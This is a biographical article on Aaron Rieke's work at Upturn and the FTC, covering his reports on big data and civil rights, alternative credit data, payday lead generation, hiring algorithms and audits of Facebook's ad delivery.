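# Aaron Rieke: a career in technology and civil rights at Upturn and the Federal Trade Commission

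## Training, first jobs and the firm that became Upturn

Aaron Rieke is an American lawyer who has worked on how data and automated decisions affect credit, jobs and advertising. Until 2022 he was managing director of Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that does research and advocacy on technology and civil rights. He then became chief of staff to Alvaro Bedoya, who was a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where Rieke had earlier worked as an attorney. He entered the field at about the time that national civil rights groups in the United States were taking their first public positions on big data. His career is worth following mainly because he has worked on the subject both as an outside researcher and as a government lawyer.

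The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can investigate and bring cases against companies that deceive their customers or treat them unfairly, including in how they handle personal data. Two other terms come up throughout Rieke's work. Disparate impact is the legal idea that a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group, such as women or a racial minority, without sufficient justification. For example, a minimum height for prison guards excludes far more women than men, so the employer has to show that the job requires it. An algorithmic audit compares how an automated system treats different groups. Outsiders often conduct these audits. They usually cannot read the code, but they can give the system inputs that differ in one respect, such as a name, and compare the results.

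### Education and first posts

Most of the record of Rieke's early career is in two short biographies that the FTC published. According to the later one, released in 2022 when Bedoya announced his first legal appointments, Rieke graduated from Pacific Lutheran University, in Washington state, and Berkeley Law, the law school of the University of California, Berkeley. He had also been a fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington, D.C., nonprofit that works on civil liberties online, and an attorney in the FTC's Division of Privacy and Identity Protection. He held the Ron Plesser fellowship, and his FTC job covered privacy and data security, according to the earlier biography, in the FTC's *Speaker Bios* for an October 2015 workshop.

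Neither biography gives any years or names a case that Rieke worked on. Both list the FTC job before the fellowship, which would fit reverse chronological order, and a fellowship is the more usual first job out of law school. In 2022, Bedoya credited Rieke with more than a decade of advising lawmakers, regulators, state attorneys general and civil society groups, so that work must have begun by about 2012. Rieke had left the agency by September 2014.

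The privacy division investigates how companies handle personal data. According to a guide to FTC enforcement from the IAPP (2017), an association of privacy professionals, the agency's consumer protection bureau approves a proposed complaint once the commission has "reason to believe" that a company has broken Section 5 of the FTC Act. The proposed complaint is not public. The division that ran the investigation proposes settlement terms, and the company can then settle or fight the case. Section 5 is a consumer law that bans unfair and deceptive practices, and a case under it does not have to show that a practice harms one race or sex more than another. Neither biography indicates that Rieke did civil rights work before his next job.

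### Robinson + Yu becomes Upturn

That job was at Robinson + Yu, a Washington consulting firm. David Robinson and Harlan Yu founded it in 2011, according to Upturn's own history.

Robinson's background was in policy and Yu's was in engineering. Robinson spent two years as the first associate director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, then left for Yale Law School, according to an announcement on the centre's blog, Freedom to Tinker. After law school he skipped the bar exam and became a consultant to public interest organisations and governments, as he recalled in a 2014 post on the blog, *If Robots Replace Lawyers, Will Politics Calm Down?* The Stanford Center for Internet and Society, where Yu was a fellow, lists his earlier jobs at Google (in engineering and public policy), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the US Department of Labor.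 He researched open government, consumer privacy and electronic voting. Yu was still a doctoral student in computer science when the firm began, since a curriculum vitae on Princeton's website dates the examination of his doctorate to 2012.

Robinson and Yu had worked together for some years by then. They co-wrote an essay that they submitted to the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* and to a 2008 conference on computers, freedom and privacy. They also looked into how hard it is to identify someone who posts anonymously online, working with the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, and Robinson wrote about the question for the Princeton blog.

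The firm's clients were nonprofits and foundations, and civil rights was at first one of several subjects, which Upturn lists alongside surveillance, anti-censorship, consumer privacy, voting and government transparency. In a statement from Upturn (2025), Yu recalled that in 2011 the founders were only beginning to see how new technologies shaped people's everyday lives. By the middle of 2014 the emphasis had shifted toward civil rights, and the firm was publishing a weekly newsletter on social justice and technology with support from the Ford Foundation. Robinson introduced the newsletter in Freedom to Tinker's *Just launched — Equal Future*. Its premise was that the main civil rights protections, in statutes and court rulings, date from a time when people made decisions about housing, lending and employment in other ways, so somebody had to check that the new methods met the same standards.

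Rieke joined the firm in this period, but no exact date is on record. The earliest firm evidence is Robinson + Yu's *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, a September 2014 report with Rieke as one of its three authors. In the introduction, the three wrote that "we" had advised a civil rights coalition earlier that year. That may mean Rieke was already there in February, or "we" may refer only to the firm. A year later the FTC gave his title as director and referred to the time before he joined Upturn, wording that fits an early colleague rather than a founder. Upturn's history lists two founders, Yu's Upturn biography says he co-founded the organisation in 2011, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *David G. Robinson* lists Robinson as a co-founder too. Rieke was an early and senior hire at a firm already named after its founders.

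The firm changed its name from Robinson + Yu to Upturn in 2015, or possibly late in 2014. InfluenceWatch's *Upturn inc*, a secondary profile, dates the change to 2015, during an expansion. InfluenceWatch is not always reliable on dates (it has Robinson leaving in 2020, two years later than the organisation's tax filings do), but the FTC's papers support this one. The firm was still Robinson + Yu on the cover of the September 2014 report, and in October 2015 the FTC was calling it Upturn, "a team of technologists based in Washington, DC".

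In 2017 Upturn became a nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, the section for charities. Upturn gives no reason for the change in its own history, but the early grants suggest that it wanted funding to cover its running costs and let it choose its own subjects, whereas a consulting firm depends on what clients want to commission. The MacArthur Foundation awarded it $750,000 over three years in 2017 for general operating support, with particular attention to the public interest effects of artificial intelligence. That October the Ford Foundation approved $525,000 for twelve months, partly for general support and partly for "institutional strengthening". Luminate, another philanthropy, committed $750,000 over three years in 2018 and again in 2021.

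Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Upturn Inc* show that the new nonprofit took in about $1.13 million in 2017 and $3.85 million in 2018. Nearly all of the money came from contributions, and Upturn reported no income from selling services in either year. Yu was president and executive director, and stayed in charge until 2026. Robinson was a managing director until August 2018, and Rieke held the same title that year.

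### The 2014 report on civil rights and big data

The September 2014 report grew out of Robinson + Yu's work as technical advisers to a coalition of civil rights and media reform groups. In February of that year the coalition, which included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an umbrella body for American civil rights organisations, endorsed the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data. The signatories wanted an end to high-tech profiling, closer scrutiny of computerised decisions, respect for constitutional principles of privacy and free association, more individual control over personal information, and protection from inaccurate data. Wade Henderson, then head of the Leadership Conference, said this was the first time that national civil and human rights organisations had spoken publicly about what privacy and big data meant for the people they represented. Policymakers,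 advocates and companies then wanted concrete examples, and the firm wrote the report to supply them, with money from the Ford Foundation.

Rieke, Robinson and Yu took their examples from newspapers, government studies and academic papers, and ran no tests of their own. They sorted the material into four chapters, on financial inclusion, jobs, criminal justice and government data. The car insurer Progressive offered discounts to customers whose monitoring device showed, among other things, that they avoided driving late at night, which made insurance relatively more expensive for people who worked night shifts. The Chicago police visited the homes of people whom an algorithm had ranked as likely to be involved in violent crime, and the city had never published a full description of what went into the ranking.

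The paper also discusses technology's benefits. It treats the census as a public good that new technology could improve, and it favours body-worn cameras for the police. It acknowledges that nobody had yet done systematic research on the cameras, and its most striking figure is thin support for a national policy. In Rialto, California, complaints against the police fell 88 percent after half of the force's 54 officers began wearing them.

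Their most detailed example is E-Verify, the federal database that employers use to check whether a new employee may legally work in the United States. More than 500,000 employers were using it by 2014. An employer enters the details from the new worker's eligibility form, and the software compares them with records from the Department of Homeland Security, the Social Security Administration and other agencies. If the details match, the worker is cleared. If they don't, the employer receives a notice that the worker may not be eligible, and the worker has to contest it, which can take weeks. Robinson + Yu reported that some employers had unlawfully cut workers' pay, restricted their work or delayed their training during that time.

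Records often fail to match for reasons unrelated to a person's right to work. Two agencies may cut off a long name at different points. Some cultures put the family name first, and some names have hyphens or unusual punctuation. People change their names when they marry or naturalise, and the old name stays in a file. A stricter matching rule produces more false alarms, and the government did not disclose the rule it used.

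A study funded by the Department of Homeland Security, using data from 2004 to 2010, found that among people entitled to work, the system wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of citizens, 0.9 percent of lawful permanent residents and 5.4 percent of other noncitizens. The reported error rates were nearly five times the citizen rate for permanent residents and 27 times for other noncitizens.

Henderson gave another figure in his foreword, writing that workers born abroad faced an error rate 20 times that of workers born in the country. Both comparisons could be right, since they divide the workforce differently (naturalised citizens are foreign-born). But the foreword cites no source for his figure, and the chapter doesn't include the numbers needed to derive it.

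The passage, headed "The Disparate Impact of Automated Matching Programs", illustrates disparate impact well because nobody needs to have intended the result, but it is incomplete as a legal argument. The error rates show an uneven burden, but they compare workers by citizenship, which relates only indirectly to race and national origin. They also don't show whether the government could justify the system as it stood or could easily have built one with fewer errors.

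Kenexa, a hiring analytics firm that IBM had bought, asked applicants for call-centre and fast-food jobs about their commutes and gave lower scores for longer ones, because people who live nearby tend to stay in the job. Its competitor Evolv left distance out of its scores because neighbourhoods differ in racial make-up and it believed that scoring distance could break equal-employment rules. Evolv had access to the same kind of prediction, so its choice shows that an employer could do without it. Rieke and his co-authors granted that the preference for shorter commutes might be accurate but asked whether it was fair, since people in poor areas far from the jobs are disproportionately people of color.

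The report also includes an early example of an outside audit. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist who had served as the FTC's chief technologist, searched for her own name on Google and noticed advertisements that referred to arrest records. She then compared searches for names associated with Black people and names associated with white people. Advertisements shown for the Black-identifying names were more likely to include the word "arrest", and the gap was too large to put down to chance.

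A test like this can show that a difference exists without showing what causes it. Instantcheckmate.com, the company selling the arrest records, denied ever trying to connect names with race. Sweeney offered one possible explanation, which was that if Google's system learned which advertisements drew clicks, it would show them at random at first and then favour those that users' prejudices led them to click. Robinson + Yu presented this as the established cause, which Sweeney's experiment had not shown.

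The recorded responses to the report were warm and came from people who had helped with it. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' press release of 12 September, *New Report Highlights Where Big Data and Civil Rights Intersect* (2014), Henderson, who had written the foreword, called the report a critical tool for getting the civil rights community heard. Malkia Cyril of the Center for Media Justice, who had commented on an early draft, called it "incredible". The other reviewers thanked in the report came mostly from advocacy and research groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Data & Society, and none came from the insurers, data brokers or hiring firms it discussed. The firm was due to present the findings to a less partisan audience on 15 September, three days after publication, at a workshop on big data run by Rieke's former employer, the FTC.

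## Credit data and payday loans: from reports to Congress

A month after the civil rights report, the firm published *Knowing the Score* (Robinson + Yu, 2014), a more technical report on consumer credit. Its cover carries only the firm's name, but Upturn's web page for the report lists Rieke as the sole author. He must have joined the firm by early 2014, because the National Consumer Law Center (2014), which represents low-income consumers, thanked him alongside Robinson and Yu in a report on big data that it finished that February.

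### New kinds of credit data

Companies such as FICO build credit scores by comparing two snapshots of the same people's credit records, typically two years apart, to find what distinguished the people who fell behind. Past payments count for 35 percent of a FICO score and the amount a person owes for 30 percent. To score someone, FICO needs at least one account that is six months old and one that a lender has reported on in the last six months. People who don't meet both requirements get no score, and many borrow from pawnshops and payday lenders.

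Alternative data is information that credit bureaus have not traditionally used in scores. In *Knowing the Score*, Rieke divided it into "mainstream" data that resembles a record of loan payments, such as monthly utility bills, and "fringe" data that does not. His examples of fringe data included a person's number of friends on a social network and how fast they scrolled through a lender's website.

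His case for the mainstream kind drew on a 2012 study of more than four million credit files by the Policy and Economic Research Council, a think tank. When the researchers counted payments such as utility bills, they could score over 80 percent of the files that had previously been too thin. A score did not guarantee a loan, and Rieke acknowledged that some borrowers would end up worse off. The National Consumer Law Center had opposed full reporting of utility bills since 2009. It argued that utilities wanted customers to pay them before other creditors, and that reporting would undercut state laws that protect people who fall behind from losing their heat or power.

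There was little public evidence either way about fringe data. ZestFinance, a startup that sold scoring software, advertised a 40 percent improvement over the best existing score in the industry. Rieke pointed out that the improvement was hard to interpret because outsiders could not tell how accurate the existing score was for the people ZestFinance assessed.

He also described how credit bureaus sold credit data for marketing. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that governs credit reports, generally forbids this, but it appears to cover only data that identifies an individual. The bureaus therefore averaged their records over a household or a few neighbouring homes and sold the results, including a list of "Credit Hungry Card Switchers".

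Rieke recommended that advocates seriously consider supporting adding mainstream data to credit files and that they treat fringe data with caution. He also recommended that regulators investigate the marketing, because outsiders could hardly measure it. Two people may see different ads because of their finances, or only because one advertiser's budget ran out between their visits.

### How a payday lead changes hands

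The next report, Upturn's *Led Astray* (2015), examined a part of online marketing that outsiders could test. It is about payday loans, which are small, short-term loans at very high interest, and the companies that find borrowers for online lenders. The report has no byline, but Upturn credits it to Rieke and his colleague Logan Koepke on its website.

They explained the trade through an invented borrower, Becky, who types "need money to pay bills" into a search engine and clicks on an ad. The click costs the advertiser $10. The advertiser is an "affiliate", a small marketer whose website looks like a lender's but makes no loans. Becky fills in a form that includes her bank account number, and the affiliate sells it for $75 to an aggregator, a larger firm that deals with many lenders.

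The aggregator then runs the form through a "ping tree". Tim Madsen, whose company was one of these aggregators, explained the process at an FTC workshop in October 2015. Software first checks that the details make sense, such as whether the address matches the zip code. It drops any lender that does not operate in the borrower's state or has taken enough applications for the day. It then offers the application to the remaining lenders one at a time, from the highest-paying to the lowest. Each lender decides within moments whether to accept. When one does, the borrower's browser goes to that lender's website. Becky's lender pays $150 for her application, and she eventually repays $1,200 on a loan of $500. FTC staff also described the ping tree in a September 2016 paper, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FTC Issues Paper on Lead Generation, Recaps “Follow the Lead” 2015 Workshop*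 (2016).

A lender that declines a payday loan application has still seen all of it, usually including the applicant's Social Security number. Madsen conceded that such a lender could sell the data. His company planted fake applications in the system to catch any that did.

After selling an applicant's details to a lender, affiliates and aggregators often sell them again, at a lower price, to debt-relief firms and other marketers. On an internet forum, Rieke and Koepke found a poster advising affiliates to look for buyers who would pay $0.50 to $2.50 for applications that the big firms had rejected. Older leads end up on marketing lists. One list openly for sale was of Hispanic mortgage holders, advertised as good targets for payday loans.

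Some buyers stole from the applicants. The FTC had recently sued two companies, LeapLab and Sequoia One, alleging that they had passed on payday loan applications to people who took money out of the applicants' bank accounts.

### The search tests and the FTC workshop

Between July and October 2015, Rieke and Koepke searched Google and Bing for phrases such as "payday loan" and "need money to pay rent". They used internet addresses in Pennsylvania, New York and Vermont, three states that tightly restrict payday lending. Payday ads appeared in all three, nearly all from lead generators rather than lenders. The two clicked through and submitted fictitious applications with local addresses, which the sites almost always accepted. One site wrongly stated that Pennsylvania let payday lenders charge any rate the borrower agreed to.

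This is good evidence that the ads reached states where the loans were illegal and that the sites did not screen out residents of those states. It is weaker evidence about lending, because Rieke and Koepke never submitted a valid bank account and so could not see whether a lender would have made a loan. They also did not report how many searches they ran or how many ads they saw.

Google already required payday advertisers to obey state law, but advertisers were ignoring the rule, and checking each ad against each state's law takes human judgment. Rieke and Koepke's main recommendation was that Google and Bing either pay for more reviewers or adopt a cruder rule that software can enforce. The companies could ban payday ads everywhere, as Facebook had done that August, or block them in the 15 states with the strictest laws, or in 24 states with significant limits. Rieke and Koepke admitted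 that a crude rule would block some lawful ads and cost the platforms revenue. They also wanted the industry's trade group to limit resale, and the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, to supervise the large lead generators.

Rieke presented the findings that same week, on 30 October, at the FTC, where he had once worked. In the FTC's transcript, *Follow the Lead* (2015), he introduces himself as "a computer nerd that got lost and briefly went to law school". His main example was MoneyMutual, a lead generator that used the television host Montel Williams in its advertising. Some borrowers who went through MoneyMutual paid as much as 1,304 percent interest, according to *Online Lead Generation* (2015), a guide by the consumer groups U.S. PIRG and CDD.

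Rieke told the panel that MoneyMutual's privacy policy gave it a virtually unlimited right to sell what applicants typed in. He said Spotify gave him stronger assurances about the music he listened to. Glenn McKay, an industry panellist, answered for the company, saying it shared personal data only with lenders under contract. He added that about a month earlier the major lead generators had agreed to hold members of their trade group to the same practice. Rieke replied that he was objecting to how few rules applied to such sensitive data, and was not alleging anything illegal.

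They also disagreed about state law. Rieke said New York's regulators had examined 800,000 leads that MoneyMutual's parent company collected there over four years and could not find one resulting loan that complied with state law. MoneyMutual had since agreed to stay out of New York and Pennsylvania, but it still took applications from 13 of the 15 strictest states. McKay answered that every lender he dealt with had a legal basis for operating, and that the courts had not settled which state's law governs a loan made online. Rieke accepted that the law was complicated, but said the result in practice was a national market that individual states could do little about.

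The moderator asked whether borrowers knew how many companies would handle their details. "Absolutely not," Rieke said, and he doubted that better disclosure could explain such a long chain. He suggested asking for the bank account later. Madsen objected that lenders needed the full form to give an answer within seconds, and that extra steps would make borrowers drop out. John Henson of LendingTree, an online loan marketplace that did not offer payday loans, added that people short of money often fill in forms on several sites, which is why they get some of the calls. Pam Dixon, a privacy researcher on the panel, agreed with him on that.

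### The 2019 testimony

On 25 July 2019 Rieke, by then Upturn's managing director, testified to the House Task Force on Financial Technology. He wrote in his statement, *Testimony of Aaron Rieke* (2019), that about 45 million Americans could not get a traditional credit score and that they were disproportionately poor, Black or Hispanic. He divided credit data into two kinds, as in *Knowing the Score*, but now called the better kind "conventional". Conventional data covered rent, utility bills and, with the customer's permission, bank transactions. Fringe data included people's social contacts, shopping habits and type of phone.

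He made five points:

- Conventional data is promising because it records how a person handles money. The evidence on whether fringe data is accurate or fair is mixed, and outsiders rarely get to test the models that use it.
- The use of bill and rent records should not weaken state and local protections. A tenant who lawfully withholds rent over bad conditions, for example, should not lose credit for it.
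- Congress and the industry should look for ways to confine the new data to credit decisions, since some employers already check applicants' credit histories.
- Predatory lenders will use the data to find people in financial trouble, so Congress should combine it with strong limits on harmful loans and vigorous enforcement. Here he cited the payday research.
- Regulators should write new guidance on testing credit models for discrimination, and should insist that lenders understand their models and that applicants can find out why they were refused.

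The phone example shows what worried him about fringe data. Research he cited had found a significant difference in default rates between iPhone and Android owners, probably because iPhone owners tend to be richer. In an invented example, 1,000 iPhone owners and 1,000 Android owners apply for a loan, and 20 of the iPhone owners and 40 of the Android owners would default. Phone type predicts default here, since Android owners are twice as likely to default. But a lender that turned down every Android owner would refuse 960 people who would have repaid in order to avoid 40 who would not.

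Now suppose the lender can also see rent records. Of the Android owners, 800 have always paid on time, and 8 of them would default. The other 200 have missed payments, and 32 of them would default. The 800 who always paid on time have a default rate of 1 percent, lower than the 2 percent among iPhone owners, yet a lender that looked only at phones would have refused them all. A lender using rent records would also make mistakes, since 168 of the 200 who missed payments would have repaid their loans, but the records at least reflect something the applicant did.

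Rieke thought the "social media scores" that journalists had been writing about were more hype than substance. He noted that Facebook banned the use of its data to decide who qualifies for credit, even with the user's consent. That was a fairly weak argument coming from him, because *Led Astray* had shown advertisers ignoring Google's written rules. He acknowledged that some companies might break Facebook's rules but doubted that it would happen on a large scale. When a congressman asked how far such data could move a person's score, he answered, "The short answer is, we don't know."

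### Rieke, Upstart and the consumer advocates

*Examining the Use of Alternative Data in Underwriting and Credit Scoring* (2020), the House Committee on Financial Services' hearing record, also includes testimony from Dave Girouard, chief executive of the online lender Upstart. Upstart added applicants' education and work history to the usual credit data and used machine learning to weight each item. Girouard said this approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 3.57 percentage points lower on average. Among people with FICO scores between 620 and 660, it approved 95 percent more. He said that every traditionally underserved group did better, and that Upstart sent the CFPB test results each quarter.

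Rieke wanted lenders to use data with an understandable link to the individual applicant's creditworthiness, a standard he took from a bank regulator's 1997 guidance. Girouard wanted regulators to judge a model by its results. He said that a model might use a thousand variables and that a lender could find out whether it was fair only by making loans, so he asked for a "sandbox" in which lenders could experiment with some legal protection. Rieke had warned that thousands of behavioural details in a complicated model could work like a zip code, which reflects who lives in an area but reveals little about any one resident.

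Upstart's figures are a serious answer to that worry because they describe actual decisions. But they came from the company and covered only its applicants. The largest gain was among people who already had a FICO score, so it does not show how much the model would help the 45 million people without one.

The challenge to Upstart's use of education came from Chi Chi Wu, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, not from Rieke. She said that more than 36 percent of non-Hispanic white Americans had a college degree, compared with 23 percent of African Americans and under 16 percent of Hispanics. She also doubted that many graduates lacked a credit record. Girouard argued that FICO scores and income were already so biased that adding education made decisions less biased.

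Wu and Rieke agreed on most things, and he credited her and her colleagues in his opening statement. She was warier of conventional data. She wanted lenders to use it only if the consumer opted in, and preferred to keep it in separate "second-chance" scores so it could not damage the records of the nearly 200 million people who already had a score. In 2014 Rieke had encouraged advocates to consider putting bill payments into the main credit files, a step her organisation opposed. In 2019 he still favoured using the data, but he told the task force to work out the safeguards closely with consumer groups.

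Federal policy on lending discrimination has since moved away from what both of them wanted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, and that November the CFPB moved to drop disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against lending discrimination. Neither step changed the statutes. In 2026 lenders that use alternative data must still give reasons for refusing an applicant, and intentional discrimination is still illegal.

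## Managing director: studies of hiring tools and online advertising

Rieke was managing director from 2017 to 2022, according to *Aaron Rieke*, a profile on Upturn's website. Yu led Upturn as executive director. The public record of Rieke's work in the job is almost all research and advocacy, though his title suggests that he also helped to run the organisation. He wrote reports, testified to Congress and took Upturn's findings to regulators. The profile calls him "flexible and pragmatic" and "a diplomatic debater".

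When the MacArthur Foundation renewed its grant to Upturn in 2020, it described two broad areas of Upturn's work, criminal justice and economic opportunity. Rieke's studies of hiring and advertising belong to the second. He wrote them with colleagues and, for the advertising work, university computer scientists.

### Predictive tools in hiring

In December 2018, Rieke and Miranda Bogen, a colleague at Upturn, published *Help Wanted*, a study of the software that employers were using to find, score and reject job applicants. They went to industry conferences, studied the products' interfaces and read the vendors' documentation, but did not test the tools on applicants. They divided hiring into four stages (sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection) and looked for ways bias could enter at each.

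Sourcing means finding people to apply. On the job site ZipRecruiter, an employer could give an applicant a "thumbs up", and the site would prompt similar people to apply. It judged similarity partly by which jobs people had applied for. If a woman often clicks on management jobs, but women whom the software considers similar mostly click on junior ones, the site may show her fewer management jobs. No employer has turned her down, and she has no way of knowing which jobs she wasn't shown.

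At the screening stage, a product called Ideal graded résumés from A to D by learning from the employer's past decisions, so it was likely to repeat whatever prejudice had gone into them. Two other vendors compared applicants with a company's best current employees, Koru through a questionnaire and Pymetrics through a set of games. That method depends on the employer knowing who its best employees are, and only 14 percent of executives in a McKinsey survey thought their companies could tell. Hiding an applicant's race or sex does not solve the problem, because other details carry the same information. One résumé-screening company found that its model treated the name Jared and a history of playing high school lacrosse as strong signs of success.

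HireVue scored recorded video interviews from 0 to 100 on factors such as word choice, tone of voice and facial expression, and employers could reject low scorers automatically. Speech recognition often does worse with regional and foreign accents, and facial analysis can do worse with darker-skinned women. Oracle sold a tool for the selection stage that predicted whether a candidate would accept a particular salary. Rieke and Bogen worried that it would carry existing pay gaps into new offers. It could also help employers guess a candidate's previous salary where the law forbids them to ask.

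Rieke and Bogen concluded that bias would arise in these hiring tools "by default" unless somebody took steps to prevent it. They based this on how the tools learn, because they had no measurements of how often bias occurred. The reasoning is strong for software trained on past hiring decisions but weaker for something like Mya, a chatbot that mostly asked applicants an employer's preset questions. Rieke and Bogen also gave vendors some credit. LinkedIn had begun to rearrange its search results so that each page had the same share of women as the whole pool of suitable candidates, and they thought other companies should consider doing the same for other groups.

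They had four recommendations:

- Employers and vendors should disclose what tools they use and allow independent audits.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, should consider new rules for predictive tools.
- Regulators and researchers should rethink what it means to "validate" a hiring test.
- Job sites and advertising platforms should look for bias in their own systems and reduce it.

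Under federal guidelines from 1978, an employer whose test screens out more of one group can defend it through validation, by showing that the scores correlate with job performance. This is a reasonable check on a test designed to measure a particular skill. But a machine-learning model is built by searching for correlations, so there will nearly always be one to show, and it may come from biased performance reviews.

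In *All the Ways Hiring Algorithms Can Introduce Bias*, a solo article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Bogen was more critical, arguing that predictive hiring technology was far more likely to erode equity than to promote it.

The two could not work out from vendors' materials which tools employers used for low-wage jobs. To investigate this for *Essential Work* (2021), Rieke, Urmila Janardan, Mingwei Hsu and Natasha Duarte submitted online applications to 15 large employers of hourly workers. They described a process in which people may fill out dozens of daunting applications and never hear back.

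In October 2019 Upturn helped to organise a meeting on hiring algorithms for about 50 lawyers, employers, software developers and researchers, according to Jenny Yang, a former EEOC official who was then at the Urban Institute, the think tank that hosted it. Yang later ran the Labor Department office that polices discrimination by federal contractors. She and other officials received a memo from Yu, Rieke and Duarte, *Urging the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination*. In November 2021 Duarte, Janardan and Rieke presented their research and policy recommendations, *Hiring Technologies*, to a task force in Illinois.

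### Who sees a job advertisement

*Help Wanted* also raised a concern about advertising that Rieke and Bogen could by then test. An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Facebook chooses which people in that audience see the ad, a step called ad delivery. Whenever Facebook has space on a user's screen, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest "total value" wins, a measure that combines the advertiser's bid with Facebook's estimates of how well the ad performs and how much it will interest that user. An ad with a lower bid can therefore win if Facebook expects the user to like it more. If women have clicked on fewer ads for some kind of job in the past, the system may stop showing such ads to women, even when the employer wants to reach them.

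*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali et al., 2019) tested whether this happened. Rieke wrote it with Bogen, also at Upturn; Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University; and Aleksandra Korolova of the University of Southern California. Ali and Sapiezynski contributed equally, and the paper credits the idea to early experiments by Hannah Masuga, a graduate fellow at Upturn.

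In 2014, Rieke wrote that outsiders could hardly determine why two people see different ads. The team worked around this by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, since Facebook tells advertisers a lot about who saw their ads.

The researchers first tested how an ad's budget affected who saw it. They ran identical ads, targeted at the same audience, on budgets from $1 to $50 a day. The share of men among the people who saw the ads fell from over 55 percent on the lowest budgets to under 45 percent on high ones. This fits an earlier theory that women cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them. To see the effect of anything else, the team had to keep the budget constant, usually at $20 a day. In the later experiments they also ran the ads at the same time, to the same people and with the same bidding strategy, so that every ad faced the same competitors and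 any difference between two audiences had to come from the ads themselves.

Facebook reported the location of the people an ad reached and the gender listed in their profiles, but not their race. North Carolina publishes voter records that include race, so the team uploaded a list of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another. They could then infer a person's race from their location.

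The team made five versions of an ad for lumber jobs, written like a normal recruitment ad and linked to lumber jobs on a real job site. Four versions pictured a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and the fifth pictured no people. All five ran for 24 hours. The target list had 900,002 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and 892,097 Black voters from four other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. In Facebook's figures, the team counted people reached around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham as white and those in the other four areas as Black, leaving out the roughly 10 percent who were elsewhere. By this count, the audience for the lumber ads was 72 percent white. It was also 90 percent male.

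The team also targeted the same list with ads for ten other occupations. The audience for taxi driver jobs was 75 percent Black, and the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female. The audience for janitor jobs was over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. Audiences for housing ads varied less, from about 51 percent Black for cheap houses to over 72 percent for luxury rentals, and differed little by gender.

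The picture was mainly responsible for this, at least in the team's tests with ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics. When they swapped the two pictures partway through a run, the proportions of men and women in the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. In another test, they made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98 percent transparent, so people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the masculine pictures still reached an audience about 60 percent male, compared with about 45 percent for the feminine ones. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

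Latanya Sweeney's arrest-record searches had left open whether an ad system picks up its bias from users' clicks. On Facebook, the skew was there from the start of an ad's run, before the system could have learned from reactions to that ad, though it may still have learned from reactions to earlier ones.

Ali and colleagues could describe only how their own ads reached people, not how lumber or housing ads did in general. They did not know which features of a job ad caused the skew, and they counted only two genders and two races. Facebook might have matched more Black than white voters to accounts, so an uneven audience alone did not show skew. The researchers therefore compared ads that ran together. They did not claim that skew was always wrong or illegal. Few people would object if mostly women saw an ad for cosmetics, but federal law forbids discrimination in advertising for jobs and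 housing.

The results for race in the job ads have another weakness, which is that they may partly reflect location. If people around Raleigh are more interested in lumber work than people around Charlotte, whatever their race, the method will count that as a racial difference. The team addressed this for the housing ads by running each one twice, the second time with the Black and white voters' areas reversed, but it ran the job ads only with the unreversed list. The gender results do not depend on location, so they are stronger evidence about jobs.

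The paper's legal argument concerned Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what other people publish on them. Facebook had argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The team called that misleading, since Facebook chose who saw the ads. They also warned that restricting advertisers' targeting options would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because advertisers would use broader audiences and leave more of the choice to Facebook. They suggested showing job and housing ads to a random sample of the target audience as one remedy.

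In March 2019, Facebook agreed to restrict ad targeting when it settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups. It later replaced a tool called Lookalike Audiences for housing ads. An advertiser gave the tool a list of people, such as existing customers, and Facebook found others like them. The replacement, Special Ad Audiences, was supposed to do this without discriminating. In December 2019, Sapiezynski, Rieke and others published a test of both tools, *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. When they gave Lookalike Audiences a list of 10,000 Black voters, the resulting audience included an estimated 61 percent of a large group of Black North Carolinians but only 16 percent of a similar group of white ones. Special Ad Audiences produced a slightly smaller skew. The team called the result on race suggestive rather than conclusive, because most of the audience was probably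 outside North Carolina, where they could not see anyone's race.

### The Meta settlement

In the spring of 2019, Facebook said publicly that there was "no evidence" its delivery system discriminated. It was responding to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which had charged it with housing discrimination on 28 March. Ali and his co-authors published their paper six days later. Facebook asked them to relabel the share of white users in their charts as "estimated". They agreed to the request, which was fair given how they had inferred race.

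HUD's case became a federal lawsuit against Meta, as Facebook's parent company was by then called. The Justice Department filed and settled the suit on the same day in June 2022. The government alleged that Meta had let advertisers target housing ads by race, sex and other protected traits, and that both its lookalike tool and its delivery system relied partly on those traits. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, and agreed to change how it delivered those ads.

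Rieke and his co-authors had tested both of these systems, but the documents do not show that their work led to the settlement. HUD had filed its first complaint, which already covered ad delivery, in August 2018, well before either paper. In its announcements, the Justice Department credits HUD's investigation and does not mention academic research. The 2019 paper did give the public the kind of evidence that Facebook had said HUD lacked.

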